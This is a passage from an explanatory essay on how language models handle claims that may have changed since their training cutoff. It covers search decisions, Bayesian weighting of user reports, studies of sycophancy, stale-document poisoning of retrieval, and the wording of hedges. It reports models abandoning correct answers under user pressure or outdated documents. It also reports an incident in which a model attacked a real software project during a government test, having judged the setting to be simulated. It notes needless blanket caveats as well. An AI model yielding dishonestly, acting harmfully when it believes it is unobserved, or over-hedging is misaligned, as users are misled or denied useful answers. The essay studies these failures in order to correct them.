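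Falling prices reduce c but not h, so even a free search is a bad idea if the claim has almost certainly not changed and the results are unreliable. A reasonable default is to search when a claim changes quickly, as prices do, when it concerns a pending matter, or when someone's health or legal position depends on it. If an answer contains more claims than the model can check, the model should start with those for which p × L is highest. In an answer about a drug, for example, it should check the dose before the name of the company's chief executive.

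### When there is no search tool

Some models run offline or inside products without web access. Such a model should first check any newer document the user has supplied. Otherwise only the user can check the claim, and c becomes the cost of the user's time. If a lookup takes two minutes, it costs 50 cents at $15 an hour. The expected loss on the quiz question was 2.8 cents, so suggesting a check would waste the user's time. The expected loss on the medical question was $2, so the model should suggest a check and name the place to look, such as the issuing body's current guideline.

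Opus 5's prompt includes a general instruction for when Claude can't search: give its latest information on matters such as current officeholders, note that this may be out of date, and point to web search. For most claims, this is more useful than a refusal. Last year's officeholder, for example, is often still in office, and the name gives the user something to look up. But if somebody might act on a figure at once and an error could cause injury, as with a child's dose, the model should give the source and leave out the number.

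## When a user or a document says the claim is out of date

A user may tell a model that the minister in its answer resigned last week, or a retrieved page may give a different dose from the one the model learned in training. The model can reject a real change because it conflicts with its training data, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture and Gemini 3 did with the date. It can also abandon a correct answer because a user insists or a page contradicts it. Training a model to avoid one error often makes the other worse, so the model needs a way to judge how much weight to give a particular contradiction.

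### A report of a change as evidence

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as a piece of evidence. They use Bayes' rule to separate justified changes of mind from *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

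The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely people are to report a change when it has happened than when it hasn't. The odds before anyone reports a change come from how often claims of that kind change.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a minister has left office since the model's training, and users are 20 times more likely to say so if it is true than if it is false. A user's report then raises the odds from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 8.6, or a probability of about 90%. If another user reports that physicists have overturned a basic physical constant, the same factor of 20 raises a prior chance of one in a million to only about 2 in 100,000. The model should probably believe the first user and not the second, although it can't check either report.

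| Claim the user says has changed | Chance before the report | After, with a ratio of 2 | After, with a ratio of 20 | After, with a ratio of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic physical constant | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Conclusion of a medical review | 2% | 4% | 29% | 89% |
| Minister in office | 30% | 46% | 90% | 99% |
| Current software version | 95% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

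With a ratio of 20, the old medical conclusion is still more likely than not to hold, but there is a 29% chance that it has changed. If a wrong answer costs $100, repeating the old conclusion has an expected loss of $29, while a search costs about 5 cents. A user's contradiction can therefore justify checking a claim even when the claim is still probably true.

The ratio of 20 is a guess, and the right figure depends on the report. "She resigned on Tuesday over the budget, and her deputy has taken over" deserves more weight than "I think she's gone", because people who are mistaken rarely supply a date, a reason and a successor. A named source adds more weight, especially if the model can open it. A motive to deceive moves the ratio towards 1. For example, someone who wants help buying a restricted chemical may say that the restriction has ended whether or not it has, so their claim is very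 weak evidence.

Repeating the claim more firmly also adds little evidence, since a sincerely mistaken person would do that too. The ratio of 400 in the table is 20 × 20, and multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the two reports are independent.

### Denying real changes

Models are most likely to reject good evidence when they are confident. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident if its verdict on a claim never varied. When a model was confidently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time. DeepSeek V3 accepted the correction 41% of the time when it was confident and 67% when it wasn't.

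Those claims came from fact-checking websites. The researchers also collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and found that models were generally more likely to accept evidence about these. That is encouraging, but a model has seen many outdated claims thousands of times and states them with confidence. *KARLA* (2026) gave a model altered facts about 400 entities. The model's accuracy on the new facts was 89.1% for the least-known quarter of the entities and 77.8% for the best-known quarter.

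*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports an extreme case from an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a UK government test. In about 1% of its justifications for treating the target as simulated, the model cited the agreement among separate sources that all carried 2026 dates as a sign of a high-quality simulation. The sources would also agree if the year really were 2026, so a model that treats their agreement as evidence of forgery can't learn the date from them, however many it checks.

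A model can also retain both the old and new versions of a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that learned an invented fact and were then trained on text that gave a different answer. They gave only the new answer to open questions but confirmed both answers when asked to verify statements. Such a model could agree with one user who states the old fact and another who states the new one. It would do better to recall its own answer before considering the user's version.

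### Giving way to users

Current models seldom abandon a fact they can easily check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with reasoning switched off on 200 questions. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed a different answer for three more turns. By the end, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to check.

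The user's method of argument made little difference. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations overall, and fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less often. Two models also ran at maximum reasoning, where their concession rates on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

A change after the cutoff probably resembles the hard puzzles more than the established facts, because a model without search can't check it. More reasoning won't help much, since it can't show who became minister last month. Models may also give in more easily when they work as agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgments in response to users' false counter-claims.

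Models that resist users' claims also tend to resist good corrections, so training a model to stand firm can have a drawback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% and 98%. The claim was correct on half of the questions, so Opus 5 rejected many corrections that it should have accepted.

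The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, and they usually followed a credible source over a user who disagreed with it. But most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned as to the tool's own output. A user can misread or invent a result, so the user's report should get less weight than the output itself.

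Prompts that warned models against sycophancy reduced both kinds of agreement. In two small open models, the researchers then set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving way to users. This also made the models less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources.

Training a model to resist pressure can have a similar side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models on four datasets to keep correct answers under pressure. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model gave in without evidence less often, but in nine of those 12 it also became worse at using real evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but corrected its errors from evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist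 pressure and to use evidence helped, though not in every case.

Ma and colleagues also found that models gave less weight to evidence when it came from a user. Gemma 3 4B corrected 60% of its errors when it received a reference note, but only 45% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

Almost all of these tests use questions whose answers don't change, so a user who contradicts a correct answer is always wrong and a model that never yields scores well. But if a user contradicts the same model about who holds a ministerial post 18 months after its training cutoff, the model would usually be wrong to reject the claim. Developers who train models not to yield should therefore include examples in which the answer has changed and the user is right about it.

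Users can help by stating the new answer instead of just objecting. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong answers that a small Qwen model had kept after being asked again. Asking yet again fixed two, starting a new chat fixed none, and supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Plausible wrong answers also persuaded the models in the study, so the results show that models respond to a specific answer but not that they can judge whether it is correct.

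### When an outdated document displaces a correct answer

Models tend to give more weight to documents than to users. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on two sets of questions and found that documents had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Most of the models were what the paper calls "impressionable". When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct one from outside on average 78% to 90% of the time, but when their own answer was correct, they kept it against a false assertion only 31% to 41% of the time.

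A document that was true when it was written can mislead a model later. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 recommendations and rules that had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each one they wrote a question and two short documents from dated official sources, one with the old answer and one with the current answer. They then counted how often the old document led a model to answer wrongly when it had answered the same question correctly without any document.

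The mildest prompt gave the old recommendation and its year, with no instruction to trust it. It overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Adding an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. The table gives results with that instruction for all four subjects.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
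|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were no safer overall. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own. But when it was given a single outdated document, it no longer answered correctly on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had gotten right.

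The figures in the table partly measure obedience, because the prompt told the model to follow the document and falsely labelled it "most current". A developer who writes such an instruction can hardly blame the model for following it, although many retrieval systems contain something similar. The 30% and 37% are better estimates of what the model does by itself. The documents were also only about a line long and lacked the clues to age that a real page might contain.

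When given the up-to-date document, each of the six open models tested gave the current answer on at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, and no answer that was correct without the document became wrong with it. Ignoring documents would therefore be a poor defence, because the models would also lose these corrections.

To test whether models can recognise when a document has expired, the researchers chose 50 changes with clear dates. They showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the question's stated date, from one when the recommendation was still valid to one when it no longer was. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases respectively.

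Some of this failure comes from missing knowledge. The dates help only if a model remembers when the advice changed, and even GPT-5 could rarely date such changes when Guan and colleagues asked. But in a separate test, models sometimes labelled a document as superseded or uncertain and still followed it in their answers. A Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents superseded, but it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

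Ranking search results by date as well as relevance reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, but wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. Clearly stating the period when a rule applies works much better, so publishers of guidelines and statutes could help by marking old versions with an end date and a link to the replacement.

### Judging a document that conflicts with memory

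Under the testimony calculation, an old document should usually carry little weight. Suppose a model remembers a guideline from 2023 and retrieves a page from 2019 with different advice. The page would contain that advice whether or not the guideline changed in 2023, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the model should keep its answer. A document's weight depends on whether it is newer than the model's latest knowledge of the subject, which may date from well before the stated cutoff if the subject is poorly covered.

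Routine beta-blockers after a heart attack that has left the heart pumping normally are among the treatments that guideline bodies have since withdrawn or narrowed, according to Ahmed and colleagues. A model that remembers the old recommendation and finds a page advising against it could examine the page as follows:

- **Date.** A page from after the cutoff can report a change that the model missed. The model should look for the date of the recommendation itself, since a website may put today's date on an old text.
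- **Mention of the older view.** A page that names the earlier recommendation and explains why it changed is much stronger evidence than one that simply gives different advice. Its author evidently knew what the model remembers and had a reason to depart from it.
- **Primary record.** The issuing body's own guideline outweighs a news summary, just as a court's opinion outweighs a blog post about it.
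- **Independent agreement.** Two sources that each have a ratio of 20 give a combined ratio of 400. Ten websites that copied one press release still count as one source.

The model should first check that the page answers the question. Tran found that a retrieved sentence without the answer corrected at most 16% of persistent errors but made up to 70% of correct answers wrong.

If the document fails these checks, the model can still mention the conflict when the user supplied the document or is likely to come across it. A user who pastes in a 2019 protocol needs to know that it looks out of date, and an answer that ignored it without comment would confuse them.

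### Anthropic's notice about two suspended models

A true report can be so strange that a careful model would doubt it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic temporarily suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of US export controls, only three days after releasing them. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so it might doubt a report of the suspension.

Without help, Opus 5 would not know about the models or the suspension. Suppose it put the chance of such an event at 1 in 1,000, and a user's report of it was 20 times as likely if the event had happened as if it hadn't. The report would raise the chance to only about 2%, so the model would reason correctly and still wrongly conclude that the event probably hadn't happened.

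The notice in Opus 5's system prompt fixes this by supplying the dates and a link to the company's statement. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events if someone asks and not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison describes the purpose as making sure that Claude doesn't give incorrect answers about the export controls. This is testimony with a very high likelihood ratio, since Anthropic knows whether it suspended its own models and users can't edit the system prompt. (They can paste a fake notice into their own messages, and the prompt tells Claude to be cautious with text there that claims to come from Anthropic.)

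The notice also includes a warning that "Things may have developed since this notice", with an instruction for Claude to look for newer information if it can search and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site. The warning is useful because the notice's wording was the same in August and in the 9 November version of the prompt, even though Anthropic had updated the list of current models a few lines above it. If the government imposed new controls, a model that relied on the notice alone would wrongly say that access had been restored for good.

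Such notices suit a few prominent changes that sound implausible, but they can't replace search or a sensible way of handling users' reports.

### Neither confirming nor denying

For everything else, Opus 5's prompt has a general rule that without search, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims it can't verify about events after May 2026. The rule would have prevented the Maduro denials. It also stops a user from getting the model to endorse an invented death or arrest. Even a 90% chance of being right is too low to state that kind of claim as fact.

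The rule also helps with surprising but true news. Suppose that on 21 November 2026 a user told Opus 5 that somebody had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Laplace's rule gave a 0.6% chance of a proof that year, and a ratio of 20 would raise this to 11%, so a model that had to give a verdict would have denied a real result. (The ratio would be close to 1 for a user who claimed to have found the proof personally, since many amateurs wrongly believe they have one.)

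A model that refuses to comment on any claim about events after its training treats likely and absurd claims alike. It gives the same answer to a user who says that a minister resigned in September and to one who says that physicists overturned a basic constant that month. The first report is about 90% likely to be true and the second about 0.002%. Refusing to comment on the second wrongly casts doubt on something the model knows, and any user can trigger this error by adding a recent date to a claim.

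Models are poor at estimating probabilities, and a clever user can make a falsehood sound plausible. These are good reasons for a model not to confirm likely claims, but much weaker reasons for a uniform rule that also keeps it neutral on absurd ones. A claim with a prior probability of one in a million remains very unlikely even after two independent reports.

A better rule would keep the refusal to confirm but let the model say how plausible the claim is. For the minister, it could answer, "That may well be right. She was in office when my training ended, but I can't check what has happened since." It can then help as if the user is correct, for instance by addressing a letter to the new minister they named. For the physical constant, it should say that the report is almost certainly mistaken and give the value it knows. If the user then produces a primary source, the model should read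 it before repeating that judgment.

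## Wording the answer

Even when a model has a good estimate of how likely a claim is to have changed, and has checked the claim if it can, poor wording can mislead the reader about how reliable the claim is.

### What a reader can learn from a flag

If 5% of a model's answers are stale and it flags them all, a flagged answer is still only 5% likely to be stale.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are stale, and flags 80% of the stale ones and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 stale answers and 95 sound ones, so about 30% of flagged answers are stale. Of the 865 unflagged answers, 10 are stale, or about 1%. The table compares this with other ways of flagging.

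| Answers the model flags | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flagged answers that are stale | Unflagged answers that are stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5% | None left unflagged |
| Half, at random | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% of stale, 30% of sound | 325 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 80% of stale, 10% of sound | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 60% of stale, 2% of sound | 49 | 61% | 2.1% |

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is stale by the share of stale answers the model flags divided by the share of sound answers it flags. If the model flags 80% of stale answers and 10% of sound ones, a flag makes the odds 8 times higher. If it flags every answer, both shares are 100% and a flag leaves the odds unchanged.

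The flags in the last row are the most believable, but they miss 20 of the 50 stale answers. Missing that many is acceptable for quiz questions but not for drug doses.

Selective flags also reduce the time readers spend checking. If each lookup takes two minutes, a reader who checks all 1,000 answers spends 40 minutes for each stale one found. Checking only the 135 flagged answers takes under seven minutes for each one found, but misses ten stale answers.

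Flagging a stable fact as possibly out of date makes readers doubt it needlessly. A reader who has learned that about 30% of flagged answers are out of date will assume a 30% chance of this for any flagged answer, including the boiling point of water. If the reader starts ignoring flags instead, they will trust the boiling point again but also ignore the warning on an old dosage. When the model flags selectively, the absence of a flag is useful too, because about 99% of unflagged answers are current.

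### Five ways to mark a claim

Suppose a model's training ended in May 2026, when a country's central bank had its main interest rate at 4%. In December, somebody asks for the current rate, and the model can't search.

| Form | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the claim | "The rate was 4% as of May 2026." | The reader has to judge whether seven months matter. |
| General hedge | "The rate is 4%, but this may have changed." | The reader can't tell how old the figure is. |
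| Named event | "The rate was 4% before the bank's June meeting." | The model has to know what could change the answer. |
| Pointer | "The bank's website shows the current rate." | The reader has to do the work. |
| Silence | "The rate is 4%." | The reader will take the figure as current. |

Giving the date of the information is the best default for a claim that may change. "As of May, the rate was 4%" adds only a few words and stays true even if the bank changed the rate in June. A model that knows today's date from its system prompt can easily write "As of December 2026, the rate is 4%", which presents a figure it last saw in May as current. Today's date is appropriate only if the model has just looked the claim up.

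OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example about the population of Paraguay. A model asked for the figure should search and then give the estimate "as of" that day. The bad answer in the example attributes its figure to the 2022 census but calls it the population "currently". The answer would have been acceptable from memory if it had left out "currently".

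A general hedge is less informative than a date because it fits any claim equally well. "I'm not sure" is also often inaccurate. The model may have reliable information about the rate in May and none about December, and giving the date conveys both.

Naming an event helps most when the reader knows something that isn't in the model's training data. Someone who remembers a rate cut in the summer can tell that the 4% is old without looking anything up. The same goes for elections, trial results and court rulings that were pending at the cutoff.

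Telling readers where to check a claim helps only if they check it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people rarely verify a model's output systematically and tend to trust answers with references, even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises the evidence as mixed: access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they give weak support. Readers could therefore mistake a suggested place to check for the source of the claim. "Check the bank's website for the current rate" is safer than "4% (central bank website)", which suggests that the model got the figure there.

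Silence is right for stable claims. For the interest rate it is the worst of the five.

### Four questions, answered badly and well

These examples assume a model with a May 2026 cutoff that answers in December 2026 without a search tool.

If a user asks at what temperature water boils, a good answer is "100 °C at sea level, and about 93 °C at 2,000 metres." The altitude is worth including because it changes the answer. A bad answer is "As of my last update, water boils at 100 °C, though you may wish to verify this," because it wrongly implies that the boiling point may have changed since the model was trained.

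If someone asks before January 2027 who the governor of Pennsylvania is, a good answer is "Josh Shapiro, whose term runs until January 2027. An election for the next term was due in November 2026." No other flag is necessary, because no change was due before January. Answering "I can't know who currently holds office" would withhold a name that is very likely right. If someone asks in March 2027, the model knows the same facts, but the date of the scheduled change has passed, so it should write "Josh Shapiro was governor as of May 2026, but a new term began in January 2027, so check the state's website."

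**What is the Riemann hypothesis, and has anyone proved it?** The plain answer that it "remains unsolved" has been wrong since November. Opening with "Based on my training data, which may be outdated, the Riemann hypothesis concerns..." is also bad, because it casts doubt on a definition from 1859. A good answer would be:

"It's the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread. Nobody had proved it as of May 2026. A proof would have made headlines, so a quick search will show whether that has changed."

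**I'm 65 and healthy. Should I take aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack?** A bad answer is "Many doctors suggest a daily low-dose aspirin at your age. Medical advice changes, so please consult a professional." The hedge is true of any medical question, and it leaves an old recommendation standing. A good answer is:

"People 60 or over usually shouldn't start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against it in 2022 because of the risk of bleeding. Its website has the current recommendation. If you already take aspirin, it's best to talk to your doctor before you stop."

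This recommendation is unlikely to have changed, but the answer should include its year, the body that issued it and a place to check for updates, because an error could injure someone. The model doesn't need to flag the statement that aspirin can cause bleeding as possibly outdated.

### Anthropic's instructions in 2026

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, so readers can see how its instructions on the cutoff have changed. Its *System Prompts* covers Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) and Opus 4.7 (16 April), whose general cutoff instructions differ only in the date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a shorter text from 1 September, and the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November is similar.

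| Situation | February to April (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7) | September (Fable 5.1) | November (Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the cutoff | Only if relevant | Only if relevant | Only if relevant |
| Doubt about a recalled fact | State it unless "absolutely certain" | State it unless certain | State it unless certain |
| A figure, name or link that Claude can't verify | No separate rule | State that when giving it, or admit not knowing | No separate rule |
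| Knowledge that newer developments could supersede | State that and point to web search | State that and point to web search | State that and point to web search |

The main improvement is the removal of "absolutely". Hardly anything a model recalls is absolutely certain, so the February wording, read literally, required a disclaimer on almost every answer. Only one model's prompt includes the rule on unverified figures, which may reflect differences between the models more than a change of policy. The rule applies equally to invented and outdated details.

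The first and last rows of the table are in tension. Claude "only mentions the cutoff when relevant", but it has to warn the person "wherever its knowledge could be superseded". Many claims could be superseded, including every record, every guideline and every statement that a problem is open. A model that takes "could" literally will flag them all, however unlikely they are to have changed. The November prompt also includes an instruction to keep caveats brief, which shortens each flag but doesn't reduce how many there are.

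One way to reconcile the two rules is to treat the cutoff as relevant only when a claim is likely enough to have changed to deserve a flag, and to include the date in that flag, where it is most useful. A model could also read the rules as asking for the warning without the date. "This may be outdated, so try a web search" would then satisfy both rules, with a general hedge and the same suggestion for every question.

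Replacing "could be superseded" with "is likely enough to have changed to affect what the person does" would remove most of the difficulty. The model would then have to estimate likelihoods. Models do this imperfectly, but when asked, they are often good at telling questions with lasting answers from those whose answers change.

These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on Claude through the API has to write its own instructions about the training cutoff.

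### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI's Model Spec advises a model to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", taking into account how uncertain the model is and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The spec lists outdated information as one of five causes of uncertainty and suggests the phrase "If my information is up to date".

It also ranks the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. So hedging costs something when the claim still holds and saves something when it doesn't. If the cost is a, the saving is b and the chance that the claim has changed is p, a flag is worthwhile when:

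p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

Suppose a needless flag costs the reader one cent's worth of attention, and a flag on a stale answer saves ten cents on average. A flag is then worthwhile if the chance that the answer is stale is above 1/11, or about 9%. The model should flag an officeholder's name if there is a 31% chance that someone else now holds the office, but not a historical date with a 0.15% chance of having changed. If a flag on a stale medical recommendation saves $50 on average, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000, so the model should flag a recommendation with even a 2% chance of having changed.

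The ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one, which matters for things that change quickly. If a software version has a 95% chance of having been replaced, "I think the latest version is 4.2" will nearly always be a hedged wrong answer. "Version 4.2 was the latest in May 2026" correctly answers a slightly different question and gives the user a starting point.

OpenAI wants models, by default, to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. This seems sensible for claims that may be out of date. A figure such as 31% would rest on a guess about how long people hold an office, and it would suggest more precision than the model has.

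The wording above is from the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback.

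### How readers respond to hedges

Nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to a warning that a claim may be out of date. The experiments so far concern uncertainty in general, or the general risks of language models, and their results may not apply to such a warning.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong ones. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This is mild evidence that a model should say "I have no information after May 2026"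 rather than "information may be outdated".

Microsoft's public guidance for designers gives examples of first-person expressions of uncertainty, including "I am 60% confident that…", which OpenAI's default would rule out. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with their own users.

Small differences in phrasing can have a very large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would do so when the answer began with a given phrase.

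| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little. But the gap between the top row and the rest is too wide to be noise. The chat models in the study also produced "I'm not sure" far more often than any other weakening phrase.

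If an officeholder has a 69% chance of still being in office, a phrase that leads 96% of people to discard the name expresses far too much doubt. "I'm fairly sure" would be closer. But people don't decide whether to rely on an answer by its probability alone, and someone with a lot at stake might reasonably check a name that is 69% likely to be right.

Broad warnings lower trust in all of a model's answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on health information with 500 American adults. The comparison group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read cards that described particular risks, with an example of each. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some also explained why models make such errors. Everyone then saw the same five conversations,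 with answers written by GPT-5.2.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones did. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. The confidence score was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards, while those who knew less mainly lost trust.

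Lower trust may be an improvement if people trusted the model too much. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If readers only become more suspicious in general, they will doubt settled facts, such as a boiling point, as well as claims that may have changed, such as a dosage. Every participant saw at least the standard disclaimer, so the experiment can't be used to tell whether that disclaimer has any effect.

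The best evidence on warning fatigue is older and comes from medicine. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in hospital software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them, often because the alert didn't apply to the patient. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their records system with each additional reminder in the same visit.

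If staleness flags worked the same way, a reader would act on each of n flags in an answer 0.7^(n − 1) times as often as on a single flag. The total number of flags acted on would be n × 0.7^(n − 1) times the figure for one flag. This multiple rises from 1.4 with two flags to 1.47 with three, then falls to 1.37 with four and 1.2 with five. Three is not a rule, because a reader of a chatbot's answer is in a very different position from a busy doctor. But the threshold formula has a gap, since it treats each flag separately when every extra flag lowers the value of the others.

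### One flag in a long answer

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences. One names an official who has a 31% chance of having left office, and the other 19 describe the history of the office. If the model ends with "some of this may be out of date", a reader who spreads the doubt evenly will give each sentence about a 1.6% chance of being out of date, which is far too low for the name and too high for the history. Putting "as of May 2026" in the sentence with the name solves both problems.

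OpenAI's Model Spec allows a qualifier either near the relevant part of a response or at the end. A qualifier about staleness is better near the claim, because people copy single sentences out of long answers, and a date in the same sentence stays with the claim.

When several claims share a date, one flag can cover them all. A table of prices needs the date only in the column heading, as in "Price, May 2026". In prose, the model can write "The prices below are from May 2026" before the list instead of flagging each price.

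When a model flags a claim as possibly outdated, it must also flag any conclusion that depends on that claim. For example, an answer might say, "As of 2024, an eviction notice needed a handwritten signature. Your landlord's email is therefore invalid." The first sentence correctly gives a date, but the tenant will act on the second, which should begin "If that is still the rule".

Marking individual claims as uncertain also risks making readers check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing uncertainty marks on single words or word fragments, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more. Marks on relations did not increase agreement, but they led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. Participants seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

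A staleness flag covers only one kind of error. When the flags are accurate, readers should check unflagged sentences less, but the model may still have garbled one of those sentences or made it up. A reader who sees one careful date may assume that somebody has verified the rest. Including the reason in the flag helps. "She was minister when my training ended in May 2026" is clearly about the passage of time, whereas "she is probably the minister" could suggest that the model has graded every sentence for reliability.

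### Text and code that people will read later

A chat answer usually has one reader, who sees it within seconds, but people may read a report, web page or program years later without knowing which model wrote it. They can't tell what date "as of my last update" refers to, so the model should write the month and year instead. It should also replace "currently", "recently" and "the latest version" this way.

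Claims that may have changed since training need their own date, separate from the date on the document. If a model writes a report in December 2026 from knowledge that ends in May, a reader will assume that everything in it was true in December. A note on method at the front can give the May date once for all these claims.

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 includes a notice that Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, "is the current president of the United States" and took office on 20 January 2025. Unless someone edits the notice, the word "current" will eventually make it partly false, even though the dated claims will stay true.

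Outdated information can do more harm in code because a program keeps using an old value without anyone rereading it. If a user asks for a program that calls Anthropic's newest model, the model will write in a name from its training data. Such names soon go out of date. The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the most recent models, and the version of 9 November lists Fable 5.2. The model would do better to put the name in a settings file, where the user can change it without editing the rest of the program, and to mention this in the reply.

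Tax rates, fees and legal thresholds deserve the same treatment, with a comment that gives the date and the issuing body. For the British sales tax, the comment could read "Standard VAT rate, 20% since 4 January 2011, not checked after May 2026. See HMRC." Constants such as pi don't need a comment because their values don't change.

Unlike prose, a program can also compare its own data with today's date. If a government sets a tax threshold for one year at a time, the code can store the last day the figure applies and stop with an error after that. The user therefore sees a warning only when the figure has expired, unless the government changes its calendar.

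Some output formats have no place for a warning that a claim may be out of date. When another program will read the output, OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to keep to the requested format and add no comments, since an extra sentence could make the output unreadable to the program. The model can use a date field if the format has one. If it doesn't, and a person will see the conversation, the warning can go in the message around the output.

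## Testing a model on changed and unchanged facts

A useful test would measure whether a model flags claims that have changed without flagging those that haven't. Many published benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) involve time, but most don't measure this.

### Three kinds of temporal benchmark

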